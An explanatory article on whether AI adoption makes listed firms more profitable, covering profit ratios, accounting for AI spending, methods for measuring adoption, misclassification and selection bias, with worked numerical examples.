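# Does adopting AI make firms more profitable? Firm-level evidence and the endogeneity problem

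## What do ROA and ROE measure, and how could AI change them?

Many researchers in economics and finance have studied whether adopting artificial intelligence (AI) makes firms more profitable. Most of their studies use listed firms, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, because these firms must publish their accounts every year. The researchers want to know, for example, whether AI is the reason when a listed firm that uses it earns more than one in the same industry that does not.

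The gap in profit between adopters and other firms does not prove that AI raises profit, because adoption may go together with other causes of profit that the data do not record. Economists call this problem endogeneity. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, give management quality as one such cause and add that profit may also lead to adoption, since successful firms can more easily afford AI.

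AI adoption here means a firm's use of AI in its own products or operations. Discussing AI in an annual report or selling AI technology to others does not count. Researchers assemble a panel, a dataset that follows many firms over several years, in which each row describes one firm in one year. Yu and colleagues' panel has 4,561 rows covering 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025.

Growth, productivity and profitability are easy to confuse in this literature. Growth is an increase in a firm's size, usually in sales or employment. Productivity is a firm's output relative to its inputs. Profitability is a firm's profit relative to its sales, assets or owners' equity. A firm can improve on one of these without improving on the others, as the examples below show.

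### The profit ratios

Large firms earn larger profits simply because of their size, so researchers divide profit by a measure of size. Return on assets (ROA) is a year's profit divided by the firm's total assets, from factories to cash, whether owners or lenders paid for them. Return on equity (ROE) is the same profit divided by shareholders' equity, which is what remains for the owners after subtracting the firm's debts from its assets. Profit margin is profit divided by revenue.

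"Profit" has several meanings. Net income is what remains after all costs, including interest and tax. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, the last two being the gradual write-down of long-lived assets. A firm's net margin and EBITDA margin can therefore move differently. Definitions of ROA and ROE also vary. *Optimizing financial success* (Kumari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), a study of US listed firms from 2003 to 2022, uses income before tax as the numerator of both. For a firm that pays tax, this gives higher ratios than net income would.

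A simple identity connects the ratios:

ROE = (net income ÷ revenue) × (revenue ÷ assets) × (assets ÷ equity)

The three terms are the net margin, asset turnover (revenue per unit of assets) and leverage (the ratio of assets to equity). ROA is the product of the first two. A firm with revenue of 1,000, net income of 80, assets of 800 and equity of 400 has a net margin of 8%, asset turnover of 1.25 and leverage of 2. Its ROA is therefore 10% and its ROE is 20%.

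AI might plausibly raise the margin or the turnover, but leverage is a financing decision that can change ROE without any change in the business. Suppose the firm borrows 100 at 5% interest at the start of the year and uses the money to buy back its own shares. Equity falls to 300, interest reduces net income by 5 to 75, and ROE rises from 20% to 25% (75 ÷ 300). If the firm also introduced an AI system that year, a researcher who saw only ROE could easily credit the AI. ROA falls slightly, from 10% to 9.4%, because net income is measured after interest. It would not have changed if the numerator were profit before interest.

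ROE is also overly sensitive to changes in profit when equity is small. If a firm has equity of 40, an extra 4 in profit raises its ROE by ten percentage points. Some listed firms have negative equity, which makes the ratio meaningless. For example, a loss of 10 on equity of −50 gives an ROE of +20%.

Kumari and colleagues measured each firm's attention to AI by the share of AI-related words in its annual report. After controlling for size, debt, age, market valuation and the previous year's performance, they found a coefficient on this share of 0.21 for ROE and 0.095 for ROA. They concluded that a focus on AI does more for shareholders' returns than for returns on assets. But ROE equals ROA multiplied by leverage, which alone would produce a gap in that direction. At a leverage of 2, extra profit from any source adds twice as many percentage points to ROE as to ROA. ROE is the noisier measure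 of whether AI improves the business.

### Productivity is a separate outcome

Labour productivity is output per worker. Studies of listed firms mostly approximate it by revenue per employee, or by value added per employee, where value added is revenue minus the goods and services the firm buys from others. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In a common formulation,

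Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is value added, K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight on capital, and A is TFP. A researcher estimates or assumes α, and whatever is left over is A.

Measured productivity can rise while profit stays the same, and the size of the rise depends on the measure. Suppose a firm has revenue of 1,000, buys inputs for 500 and employs ten people at a wage of 30 each. It then replaces two of them with an AI service that costs 60, the same as their combined wages, so profit is unchanged. Revenue per employee rises 25%, from 100 to 125. Value added falls from 500 to 440 because the AI service is a purchased input, but value added per employee rises 10%, from 50 to 55. With α at 0.4 and capital unchanged, TFP rises by less than 1%.

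Yu and colleagues use revenue per employee because TFP needs much richer data and stronger modelling assumptions. Most panels of listed firms have the same data limitation, since annual accounts include headcount and revenue but little information on hours worked, skills or the physical quantity of output.

### From AI to profit

AI can raise a firm's profit by lowering costs, helping the firm produce more with the same resources, giving it new products to sell, or improving existing products enough that the firm can charge more for them. The table applies each of these to the firm from the earlier example, ignoring the cost of the AI for now.

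| Change | Revenue | Net income | Assets | Net margin | ROA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 80 | 800 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Costs fall by 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 800 | 9.0% | 11.25% |
| Same assets yield 5% more sales at the same margin | 1,050 | 84 | 800 | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| New product adds 10% to revenue, profit and assets | 1,100 | 88 | 880 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Prices rise by 1%, with volumes and costs unchanged | 1,010 | 90 | 800 | 8.9% | 11.25% |

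The new product makes the firm 10% larger and leaves ROA unchanged. A study could find faster sales growth among AI adopters, or no change in their profitability, and either result would be consistent with this case. Higher output from the same assets raises ROA but not the margin, so a researcher who looked only at margins would miss it. The price rise has the same effect on profit as the cost saving, but it also raises revenue per employee by 1%, even though employees produce no more than before.

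The firm may not keep these gains. If its competitors buy the same AI tools, competition may push prices down until customers receive most of the savings.

### When the cost reaches the accounts

AI also costs money, and accounting rules determine when that cost reduces reported profit. A firm that expenses a cost deducts all of it from profit in the year it arises. If the firm capitalises the cost instead, it records an asset and deducts the cost in instalments over the asset's life. For intangible assets such as software, this is called amortisation.

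Suppose the firm spends 20 on an AI project that brings no benefit. We ignore tax and calculate both ratios on opening balances. If the firm expenses the 20, net income falls to 60, ROA to 7.5% and ROE to 15%. If it capitalises the 20 and spreads it evenly over five years, it deducts only 4 in the first year, so net income is 76, ROA 9.5% and ROE 19%. To extend the example to a second year, suppose the firm pays its shareholders 80 at the end of the first.

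| Treatment | Net income, year 1 | ROA | ROE | Net income, year 2 | ROA | ROE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensed at once | 60 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 80 | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Capitalised over five years | 76 | 9.5% | 19.0% | 76 | 9.5% | 19.2% |

The ranking reverses in the second year, because the firm that expensed the project has no further cost to deduct and has fewer assets and less equity to divide by. Its ROA rises to slightly above the original 10%, even though the project achieved nothing. Expensing alone can therefore produce a J-curve, in which measured performance falls early in adoption and rises later. Economists often look for this pattern in the effects of a new technology.

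EBITDA is even more sensitive to this choice. If the firm's EBITDA before the project was 150, expensing the cost cuts it to 130 and the EBITDA margin from 15% to 13%. Capitalising the cost leaves the margin at 15% in every year, because the cost is then recorded as amortisation, which EBITDA excludes. Investors have raised this with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for US companies. According to FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (2025), some said that capitalising the cost of revenue-producing software makes EBITDA less useful, and many wanted to know the capitalised amounts so that they could include them in current earnings.

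### Which AI costs firms expense

Neither US nor international accounting standards have separate rules for AI. Firms apply older rules on software, research and intangible assets, under which they expense most AI spending immediately.

Listed firms in Europe and many other parts of the world follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) requires a firm to expense all research. The firm capitalises only what it spends on development after it can show that the project is technically feasible, that it intends to finish the project and has the resources to do so, that it can use or sell the result, that the result will probably bring economic benefits, and that it can measure the cost reliably. In the standard's example, a firm spends 1,000 on a new production process in one year but meets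 these conditions only on 1 December. The 900 it spent before that date remains an expense permanently, and the other 100 becomes an asset.

The US rules use a different threshold but have a similar effect on experimental work. Under the 2025 amendments, mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, a firm starts to capitalise software for its own use once management has committed the money and completion is probable. Completion is not considered probable while novel features remain unproven. In one of FASB's illustrations, a company works on novel software for more than two years but capitalises only one month of eligible costs, because it resolves the uncertainty in March of the third year and finishes testing that April. FASB declined to give specific guidance on the cost of training an AI model.

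A typical adopter, though, develops little AI itself and mostly pays for access to someone else's model. The accounting firm Crowe reports that these enterprise agreements commonly cost $1 million or more a year. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) explains that the customer usually doesn't take possession of the software, so the subscription is a service and the fee is an expense of the period. The IASB's interpretations committee reached the same view of hosted software in 2019. When a firm uses an outside model to serve customers, the usage fees are normally a cost of revenue, so they lower the margin in the same period as the sales they support.

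Whether a firm expenses or capitalises salaries and computing costs depends on the work they pay for. Crowe distinguishes between finding out whether an approach works, which is research and so an expense, and carrying out a settled plan. Once a firm has chosen a model, a method and a dataset, it can capitalise the pay and cloud computing costs of the engineers who adapt the model, to the extent that its records tie both to the project. Retraining a model later just to keep it accurate is maintenance, which is an expense. Staff training is also an expense under both sets of rules.

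According to KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026), US firms generally expense data they generate themselves, but can often capitalise data they license from others and amortise it over its useful life. Two firms could therefore train equally good models, one on its own customer records and one on a licensed dataset, and report different profits that year. The accounting for hardware depends on whether a firm buys equipment, leases it or uses capacity as a service, according to EisnerAmper's *US GAAP Considerations for AI Infrastructure* (2026). Servers that a firm buys become assets and reduce net income through depreciation, whereas fees for general cloud capacity are expensed immediately.

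Whether a firm capitalises or expenses its AI spending can depend on how well it keeps records. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* describes a company that prepays $1 million for a million AI credits. In one month it uses 200,000 credits on a qualifying software project, 100,000 on maintenance and 50,000 on general research. It capitalises $200,000 and expenses $150,000. If the company couldn't separate the uses, Deloitte's guidance would point to expensing all of it. A company-wide subscription that every department uses is an expense in any case, even if programmers spend much of their day on it.

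In practice, most AI adoption therefore lowers profit immediately and adds little to the balance sheet. Yu and colleagues describe this pattern in the S&P 500, where all firms except a few technology giants treat spending on AI engineers, model access and cloud computing as operating costs. They think this is probably why a firm's level of AI adoption has almost no relation to its capital expenditure. Ideally, researchers would undo these accounting differences before comparing firms, but they can seldom do so from published accounts. FASB considered requiring companies to disclose their annual software spending, both capitalised and expensed, but decided against it.

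## How do researchers tell which listed firms have adopted AI?

Company accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers analyse what executives tell investors, count employees with AI skills, survey managers, or obtain records of AI purchases and use. Each method identifies a somewhat different set of firms as adopters. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) argues that the choice of data can therefore change a study's conclusions.

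### Producing AI and using it

A firm that develops AI can profit by selling it, but a firm that adopts AI profits only if it improves the firm's own products or operations. Of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci (2026) reviewed in *From the firm- to the application-level*, 35 examined adoption and nine examined invention. Which of the two a study can examine often depends on its data, because patent records cover only firms that develop AI and a single vendor's customer records cover only firms that buy it.

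Only six of the 44 studies compared firms that build AI with firms that buy it. In one of them, the builders' productivity gains remained after controlling for selection, but the buyers' gains did not. Results for firms that build AI may therefore not apply to firms that buy it.

Some cases are hard to classify. In 2025, the accounting firm KPMG applied an AI assistant from the software company SAP to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own documents on past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half. KPMG did not train a model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant but do not have KPMG's archive. Castellacci calls this co-invention, meaning that a firm finds a new use for technology it did not develop. None of the 44 studies examined co-invention.

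### Annual reports and earnings calls

The simplest text measure is a count of AI-related words in annual reports, like the one Kumari and colleagues used. It takes little work and covers many firms over many years. However, it measures how much a firm writes about AI, including in passages about competitors, regulation and risk, and it misses firms that use AI without mentioning it.

Language models can take context into account. Yu and colleagues used one to score 10-Ks, the annual reports that US listed firms file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because a full 10-K can be too long for a model to process reliably, they first extracted every paragraph that contained a term from a list of AI keywords. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to give these paragraphs a single score from 1 to 5. The examples below are from 2024.

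| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of current adoption | Everest mentions AI only in connection with cybersecurity regulation |
| 2 | Exploring AI or building the capacity to use it | Best Buy trains staff in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes, with no emphasis on financial effects | Fiserv uses AI in customer service, analytics and fraud prevention |
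| 4 | Production-level use with explicit expectations of financial results | FedEx uses AI to improve its operational efficiency |
| 5 | AI is central to strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI to rank content, serve advertisers and develop products |

The adoption rate depends heavily on which score counts as adoption. In 2025, 21% of S&P 500 firms scored 4 or 5, but 82% scored at least 2.

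The top two scores also depend partly on what a firm writes about financial results. If two firms use the same AI system equally widely but only one profits from it, that firm is more likely to describe financial benefits and so receive the higher score. The rubric itself could therefore create some of the correlation between score and profit.

To validate the scores, Yu and colleagues averaged them by industry and compared the averages with two other sources. The correlation with a Census Bureau survey of US businesses was 0.76 over 2023–2024. The correlation with data from Ramp, a corporate card provider that publishes the share of its business customers that pay for AI, rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. Yu and colleagues caution that neither source closely matches the S&P 500, since the Census survey includes private businesses and Ramp's customers are mostly smaller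 companies.

These correlations are good evidence that the scores rank industries sensibly. They are much weaker evidence that the scores rank firms correctly within an industry, which matters more when comparing similar firms' profits. Yu and colleagues checked individual firms' scores by hand and found them largely in line with common expectations. For example, six of the seven largest technology companies, all but Apple, have scored 5 since 2023.

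*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) instead uses earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives present their results and answer analysts' questions. Rice and Guerrini, economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, searched 340,361 transcripts from 2010 to 2025 for AI keywords. They gave GPT-4.1-mini each sentence they found, along with the sentences before and after it. The model labelled the sentence 1 if the company was using AI and 0 if not, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

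Their broad definition of adoption includes pilots, investments and hiring for AI projects, so a firm could qualify well before it reached a 4 on Yu and colleagues' scale. It excludes general commentary and plans more than three months away. The model classified a remark by the chipmaker Infineon that the spread of AI was an attractive opportunity as non-adoption. It did the same with a greeting from a company called SES AI, which a keyword count would have included.

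Rice and Guerrini labelled 500 sentences by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs on 87.2%. The match rate was 94–100% at the extremes of the confidence scale but only 71% for scores of 70 to 79. They chose the model and prompt by testing 18 combinations on hand-labelled sentences. If these were the same 500 sentences, the 87.2% figure probably overstates the model's accuracy a little.

The error rate for sentences can differ from the error rate for firms because Rice and Guerrini count a firm as an adopter only after two consecutive AI-positive quarters. This rule excludes isolated mentions, such as an answer to one analyst's question. By this rule, 2,756 of their 13,331 firms adopted AI at some point. A firm keeps the label permanently, even if it later abandons the technology.

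### Exaggerated claims

Executives can overstate their firm's use of AI to impress investors, a practice called AI washing. Yu and colleagues chose 10-Ks partly because US law prohibits materially false statements in them. The prohibition probably discourages exaggeration, but companies have made false claims about AI in other SEC filings.

The restaurant-technology company Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking drive-through orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), five of the company's registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023 claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. But the first version of Presto's own technology only converted speech to text, and workers in countries including the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version still needed a person for about 70% of orders. Before September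 2022, every unit Presto had deployed ran on another company's technology, which Presto did not adequately disclose. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

*'AI-Washing'*, a note by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, describes the Presto case as probably the SEC's first AI-washing action against a public company. Presto was selling AI, but firms that only use AI can exaggerate too. A language model that reads only a firm's own disclosures is unlikely to detect a false but specific claim.

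In March 2024, the SEC brought cases against two investment advisers, which settled for a combined $400,000 (Fortune, 2024). Investors filed several lawsuits over AI washing against public companies in 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). That October, the SEC's enforcement chief said the agency was reviewing AI companies' disclosures (EconoTimes, 2026). These cases show that exaggeration happens, but not how common it is among listed firms.

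Researchers studying Chinese listed firms have tried to distinguish firms that use AI from those that only talk about it. In *Artificial intelligence adoption and corporate ESG performance*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, but their measure of adoption would also work in studies of profit. They labelled more than 38,000 sentences from annual reports as "Applied" (AI already in use), "Planned" or "General Mention". They trained a Chinese language model, Qwen2.5-72B, on these labels and ran it on the parts of 2009 to 2022 reports where management discusses the business. On 500 deliberately ambiguous sentences, it identified applied AI more precisely than the baseline models.

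This approach can filter out plans and generalities, but it cannot detect when a firm falsely claims to be using AI already. The threshold is also low, because one "Applied" sentence makes a firm an adopter for that year. Suppose a report contains ten sentences about AI, none of which describes real use, and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly labeling each one "Applied". The chance of wrongly counting the firm as an adopter is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

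By this measure, firms had adopted AI in 69% of firm-years, and more than 80% of Chinese listed firms were using it in 2022. That year, only 5% of S&P 500 firms scored 4 or 5 on Yu and colleagues' scale. Much of this gap probably comes from the different definitions of adoption.

### Employees and job adverts

Hiring data avoid some of these problems, since employing AI specialists costs more than talking about AI. The best-known measure of this kind comes from Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, who combined 180 million US job adverts with 535 million employment profiles from around the world. They began with the adverts, and calculated how closely each of about 15,000 skills was related to AI:

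AI-relatedness of a skill = (jobs that require the skill and also mention a core AI term) ÷ (all jobs that require the skill)

The core terms were artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, scored 0.9, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. Babina and colleagues averaged the scores of all skills in an advert and classified the job as AI-related if the average exceeded 0.1. An advert that asked for TensorFlow would qualify even if it listed seven other skills with no connection to AI.

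They then searched the job titles, descriptions, patents, publications and awards in the employment profiles for the 67 most AI-related terms. Their main measure is the share of a firm's US employees who work on AI. They prefer it to the share of job adverts that are for AI work, because adverts would make a firm that cannot fill its AI vacancies look like a heavier adopter than it is. Profiles also capture specialists who join through an acquisition.

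The two measures agree only moderately, with a rank correlation across firms of 0.27 in 2010 and 0.48 in 2018. AI workers made up only 0.29% of employees in 2018, and the median firm's share did not change between 2010 and 2018. Babina and colleagues excluded technology firms from their main analysis to study the use of AI rather than its invention.

Hiring data mostly capture firms that build or adapt AI themselves, which is their main weakness. A firm that subscribes to an outside model may need no specialists. Babina and colleagues found similar results when they added the use of external AI software to their measure, but their data end in 2018, before subscriptions to generative AI became common.

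### Surveys, purchases and usage

Surveys can find firms that use AI without disclosing it or hiring specialists, but the results depend on how the question is worded. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked US businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it replaced this phrase with "any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the increase came from uses that the old question had missed, such as marketing and administration. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms were using AI.

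To study profit, researchers also need to match each answer to a firm's accounts. Yu and colleagues could not do this with the Census results, which they could use only as industry averages.

Vendor records show what firms buy and how much they use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, to the finances of US listed companies. It compared 417 companies with usage data to 11,784 that had no matching account. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI.

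Some companies in the comparison group probably use AI from other vendors, or have employees who use ChatGPT through personal accounts. Chatterji and colleagues removed known customers of OpenAI's other products from the group, but they could not see purchases from its competitors. They warn that the remaining AI use could make the differences between adopters and other firms look smaller than they are.

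Usage records also show changes in how much organisations use AI after adopting it, which a yes/no measure misses. Among organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text the system generated rose almost fourfold by March 2026.

### The changing meaning of "AI"

In data from the 2010s, AI mostly means machine-learning systems, often built by a firm's own specialists, that predict, classify or recognise images. In more recent data, it often means generative models, which produce text, code or images. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), for example, measures adoption by mentions of generative AI skills in US job adverts. Some firms now use agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Castellacci treats agents as a way of deploying existing kinds of AI, not as a separate technology.

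Rice and Guerrini also found that in 2015, about 80% of AI-positive calls discussed AI only in products or customer services. By the end of 2025, the largest group, at 46%, discussed both products and internal operations, and about 20% discussed only internal use.

A study that uses one yes/no variable for AI adoption across both periods therefore averages over technologies with different costs. A result for firms that hired machine-learning engineers in 2015 may not apply to firms that bought chatbot subscriptions in 2025.

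### How labelling errors change the results

Even with a clear definition, researchers will misclassify some firms. Suppose that 15% of the firms a researcher labels as adopters do not use AI, and 10% of those labelled as non-adopters do. Let A be the average ROA of true adopters and N that of true non-adopters. If the errors are unrelated to profit, the averages are:

Labelled adopters: 0.85A + 0.15N

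Labelled non-adopters: 0.10A + 0.90N

Measured gap: 0.75A − 0.75N = 0.75 × (A − N)

The measured gap is 75% of the true one, a shrinkage that economists call attenuation. In general, the measured gap is 1 − a − b times the true gap, where a and b are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups.

Labelling errors shrink the measured profitability gap between adopters and non-adopters more when adoption is rare. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of adopters and 90% of non-adopters correctly. If half of all firms use AI, 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, and the measured gap is 80% of the true one. If only 5% of firms use AI, about two-thirds of the firms labelled as adopters are false positives, and the measured gap is 32% of the true one. Because fewer firms used AI in 2012 than in 2025, the same classifier could produce a much smaller gap for 2012 even if the true gap were the same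 in both years.

Rice and Guerrini found signs of attenuation in their estimates for growth. When they accepted only classifications with at least 90% confidence, the estimated fall in annual growth after adoption increased from 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points for employment and from 2.0 to 4.0 points for revenue. However, the stricter rule halved the number of matched adopters. Those that remained may have been heavier users of AI, which could also explain the larger estimates.

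If the errors are related to profit, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Suppose a researcher labels 100 firms as adopters and 100 as non-adopters, with the same error rates as before. True adopters have an average ROA of 10% and true non-adopters 6%, so the true gap is 4 points. The table shows how the measured gap depends on the average ROA of the 15 non-adopters that the researcher mistook for adopters.

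| Average ROA of the 15 firms | Labelled adopters | Labelled non-adopters | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (errors unrelated to profit) | 9.4% | 6.4% | 3.0 points |
| 12% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 1.2 points |
| −6% | 7.6% | 8.2% | −0.6 points |

Profitable firms might exaggerate their use of AI because they have larger investor-relations departments, which would inflate the measured profitability gap between reported adopters and other firms. But struggling firms might also exaggerate to attract investors, which would shrink the gap or even reverse it. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

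Many studies use firm fixed effects, a separate intercept for each firm, so that the regression relates changes in a firm's profit to changes in its own adoption. This removes the error if a firm exaggerates its adoption equally every year. But fixed effects worsen the distortion from errors that vary from year to year, because few firms adopt AI in any given year, while any firm's label can change by mistake.

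Labelling errors can shrink an estimate more when it relies on changes within firms. Suppose a researcher follows 100 firms for two years. Forty use AI in both years, 50 in neither, and ten adopt it in the second year. Each firm's label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong each year. Comparing labelled users with labelled non-users in the second year recovers 90% of the true gap. With firm and year fixed effects, the estimate relies on firms whose labels change. On average 17.6 do, but only about nine of them are real adopters labelled correctly in both years. The share of the true effect recovered is the covariance of the true and labelled changes divided by the variance of the labelled changes, which is 0.081 ÷ 0.168, or about 48%. Rice and Guerrini's permanent label prevents firms from switching back and forth, but a firm wrongly labelled an adopter keeps that label.

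## Why do stronger firms adopt AI sooner, and how does that distort the comparison?

Even if every firm were correctly labeled as an adopter or non-adopter, comparing the two groups' profits would be misleading, because managers choose whether and when to adopt AI. Firms with capable managers, good data and plenty of cash find AI easier to introduce, and these advantages would raise their profits even without AI. Economists call this problem selection, and it can make AI look profitable even when it has no effect on profits.

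### What makes a firm likely to adopt

Management skill doesn't appear in company accounts, but the UK's Management and Expectations Survey scores firms from 0 to 1 on four practices: continuous improvement, use of performance indicators, monitoring of targets, and employment practices. *More than plug and play* (2026) found that firms with higher scores were significantly more likely to adopt AI. The scores date from 2020 and the adoption data from 2023, according to *More than just plug and play* (2026), a brief on the same research. The comparison controls for labour productivity, size, age, industry, region, family management and foreign ownership.

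The management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised equipment or specialised software, which suggests that well-managed firms don't simply buy every new technology. Researchers studying profit therefore probably can't remove the influence of management by controlling for a firm's general spending on technology. However, some firms using AI in 2023 may have started before 2020, so AI could have contributed to their scores.

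Good managers might be keener on AI or better at introducing it. The UK's statistics office, ONS (2025), found that among firms that planned in 2023 to adopt AI, those with higher management scores were more likely to have done so in 2024. Since all these firms intended to adopt, this suggests that management affects whether a firm can carry out its plans.

AI is also easier to introduce in a firm that already has suitable data, software and ways of working. Chatterji and colleagues estimated these assets from listed companies' past spending. They added up each company's spending on research and development (R&D) and on selling, general and administrative costs (SG&A), which include marketing and head-office salaries. To allow for ageing, they wrote off 15% of the R&D total and 20% of the SG&A total each year. They took capitalised software from the balance sheet.

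Companies with more of each asset per employee in 2021 were more likely to be using ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024–2025. Companies with twice as much accumulated SG&A per employee had an adoption rate about 1.4 percentage points higher. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so it cannot have caused these differences in assets.

But SG&A per employee may partly measure the type of work a company does. Companies with many office workers spend more on SG&A and also have more uses for a chatbot. Two other results fit this explanation. The SG&A coefficient halved and lost statistical significance when Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology and other R&D-intensive sectors. Companies with more buildings and equipment per employee were also generally less likely to adopt AI.

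Firms with skilled staff are also more likely to adopt AI. In the UK part of *Firm Data on AI*, the survey of senior executives, average pay was among the most reliable predictors of AI use, along with labour productivity, number of employees and younger directors. The OECD's *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, which covers 15 countries, identifies education, computing skills and existing digital technology as important for adoption, and attributes part of adopters' productivity lead to them.

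Some costs of AI are similar for large and small firms, which favours large ones. Yu and colleagues point out that a firm must either pay for its own model training and data or wait until general-purpose systems are accurate enough for its needs. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, median revenue in 2024 was $2,275 million for adopters and $210 million for non-adopters. A fixed cost of $1 million would be 0.04% of revenue for the median adopter and 0.5% for the median non-adopter, or about 0.5% and 6% of profit at a net margin of 8%.

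Larger companies are more likely to adopt AI even within the same industry. Those in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise than other companies.

### How adopters differed before they adopted

Much of this evidence concerns size and productivity, but researchers studying profit need to know whether adopters were already more profitable. Rice and Guerrini compared adopters with non-adopters over the two years before adoption using standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation so that variables in different units are comparable. The last column below converts each gap into the share of non-adopters that the average adopter would exceed if both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

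| Trait before adoption | Gap in standard deviations | Average adopter exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (log) | 0.51 | 69% of non-adopters |
| Revenue (log) | 0.21 | 58% |
| Total assets (log) | 0.15 | 56% |
| Operating margin | 0.06 | 52% |
| EBITDA margin | 0.04 | 52% |

Before adopting AI, adopters had many more employees than non-adopters but only slightly higher profit margins. If these small gaps in margins would have persisted without AI, a simple comparison of margins after adoption overstates AI's effect by roughly the same amount. However, normal margins vary so much between industries that a small average gap could hide a larger one within particular industries.

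Babina and colleagues tested which traits of firms outside the technology sector in 2010 predicted growth in their share of AI workers by 2018. When they tested ROA on its own, firms with an ROA ten percentage points higher increased their AI share by 0.14 standard deviations more. When they added size, cash, age and other traits, the coefficient on ROA fell by almost 90% and was no longer significant. Size and cash remained strong predictors. Firms that held ten percentage points more of their assets in cash increased their AI share by about 0.3 standard deviations more.

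Profit may still affect adoption. Profitable firms accumulate cash, so if they use that cash to finance AI, a regression that includes cash will show the effect of profit in the coefficient on cash. But that coefficient does not prove that firms use cash to pay for AI, since they may hold cash because they expect good investment opportunities.

The timing is less clear for productivity because *Firm Data on AI* calculated value added per employee from each firm's latest accounts, some of which probably cover years when the firm already used AI. But most executives reported that AI had not yet affected productivity, so adopters' higher productivity probably has other causes.

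### How to calculate the bias

Suppose a firm's ROA depends on AI adoption and on firm quality, meaning traits such as management skill that the data do not record:

ROA = α + βA + γQ + ε

Here A is 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, Q is quality, β is the true effect of AI and γ is the effect of quality on profit. The constant α is the ROA of a non-adopter with zero quality, and ε is all other causes of profit, which we assume are unrelated to adoption.

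A researcher who can't observe Q has to regress ROA on A alone. The resulting coefficient is the covariance of ROA and A divided by the variance of A. Substituting the equation for ROA shows what the estimate tends to as the sample grows:

Estimated effect → β + γ × Cov(A, Q) ÷ Var(A)

The last term is the omitted-variable bias. Because A is either 0 or 1, Cov(A, Q) ÷ Var(A) equals the average quality of adopters minus that of non-adopters. The bias is this difference multiplied by the effect of quality on profit. It is zero only if quality has no effect on profit or if adopters and non-adopters have the same average quality.

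In the following example, AI has no effect on profitability. There are 100 good firms, each with an ROA of 10%, and 100 weak firms, each with an ROA of 4%. Sixty of the good firms adopt AI, but only 20 of the weak ones do.

| | Adopters | Their ROA | Non-adopters | Their ROA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good firms | 60 | 10% | 40 | 10% |
| Weak firms | 20 | 4% | 80 | 4% |
| All firms | 80 | 8.5% | 120 | 6.0% |

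Adopters appear to gain 2.5 percentage points, although AI makes no difference among either good or weak firms. The formula gives the same answer. If Q is 1 for good firms and 0 for weak ones, γ is 6 percentage points. Good firms make up 75% of adopters and 33.3% of non-adopters, so the bias is 6 × (0.75 − 0.333) = 2.5 percentage points.

A larger sample does not help. With 20,000 firms in the same proportions, the gap would still be 2.5 points but the standard error would be smaller, so the researcher would be more confident in a false result.

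Controlling for an imperfect measure of firm quality can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a management score correctly classifies 80% of good firms and 80% of weak ones. Among the 100 firms that score well, 80 are good and 20 are weak. Good firms are still more likely to adopt AI than weak ones, both in this group and among the firms that score badly. Controlling for the score therefore removes only about a third of the bias and leaves an apparent gain of 1.7 points.

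The bias doesn't necessarily shrink as AI spreads, either. Suppose that a few years later, 99 of the good firms and 80 of the weak ones use AI. Almost all the remaining non-adopters are weak. Adopters now have an average ROA of 7.3% and non-adopters 4.3%, so the false gain has grown to 3.0 points. This matters for studies of recent data that set such a low threshold for adoption that most firms count as adopters, because the few remaining non-adopters may be unusual in many other ways.

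### When profit or expected demand leads to adoption

Adoption and profit can also go together for reasons other than firm quality. One is reverse causality, where profit leads to adoption, for example because a good year pays for an AI project. Another is anticipation, where managers adopt AI because they expect demand to grow. Both differ from a lasting advantage in quality, and they produce different errors in the comparison.

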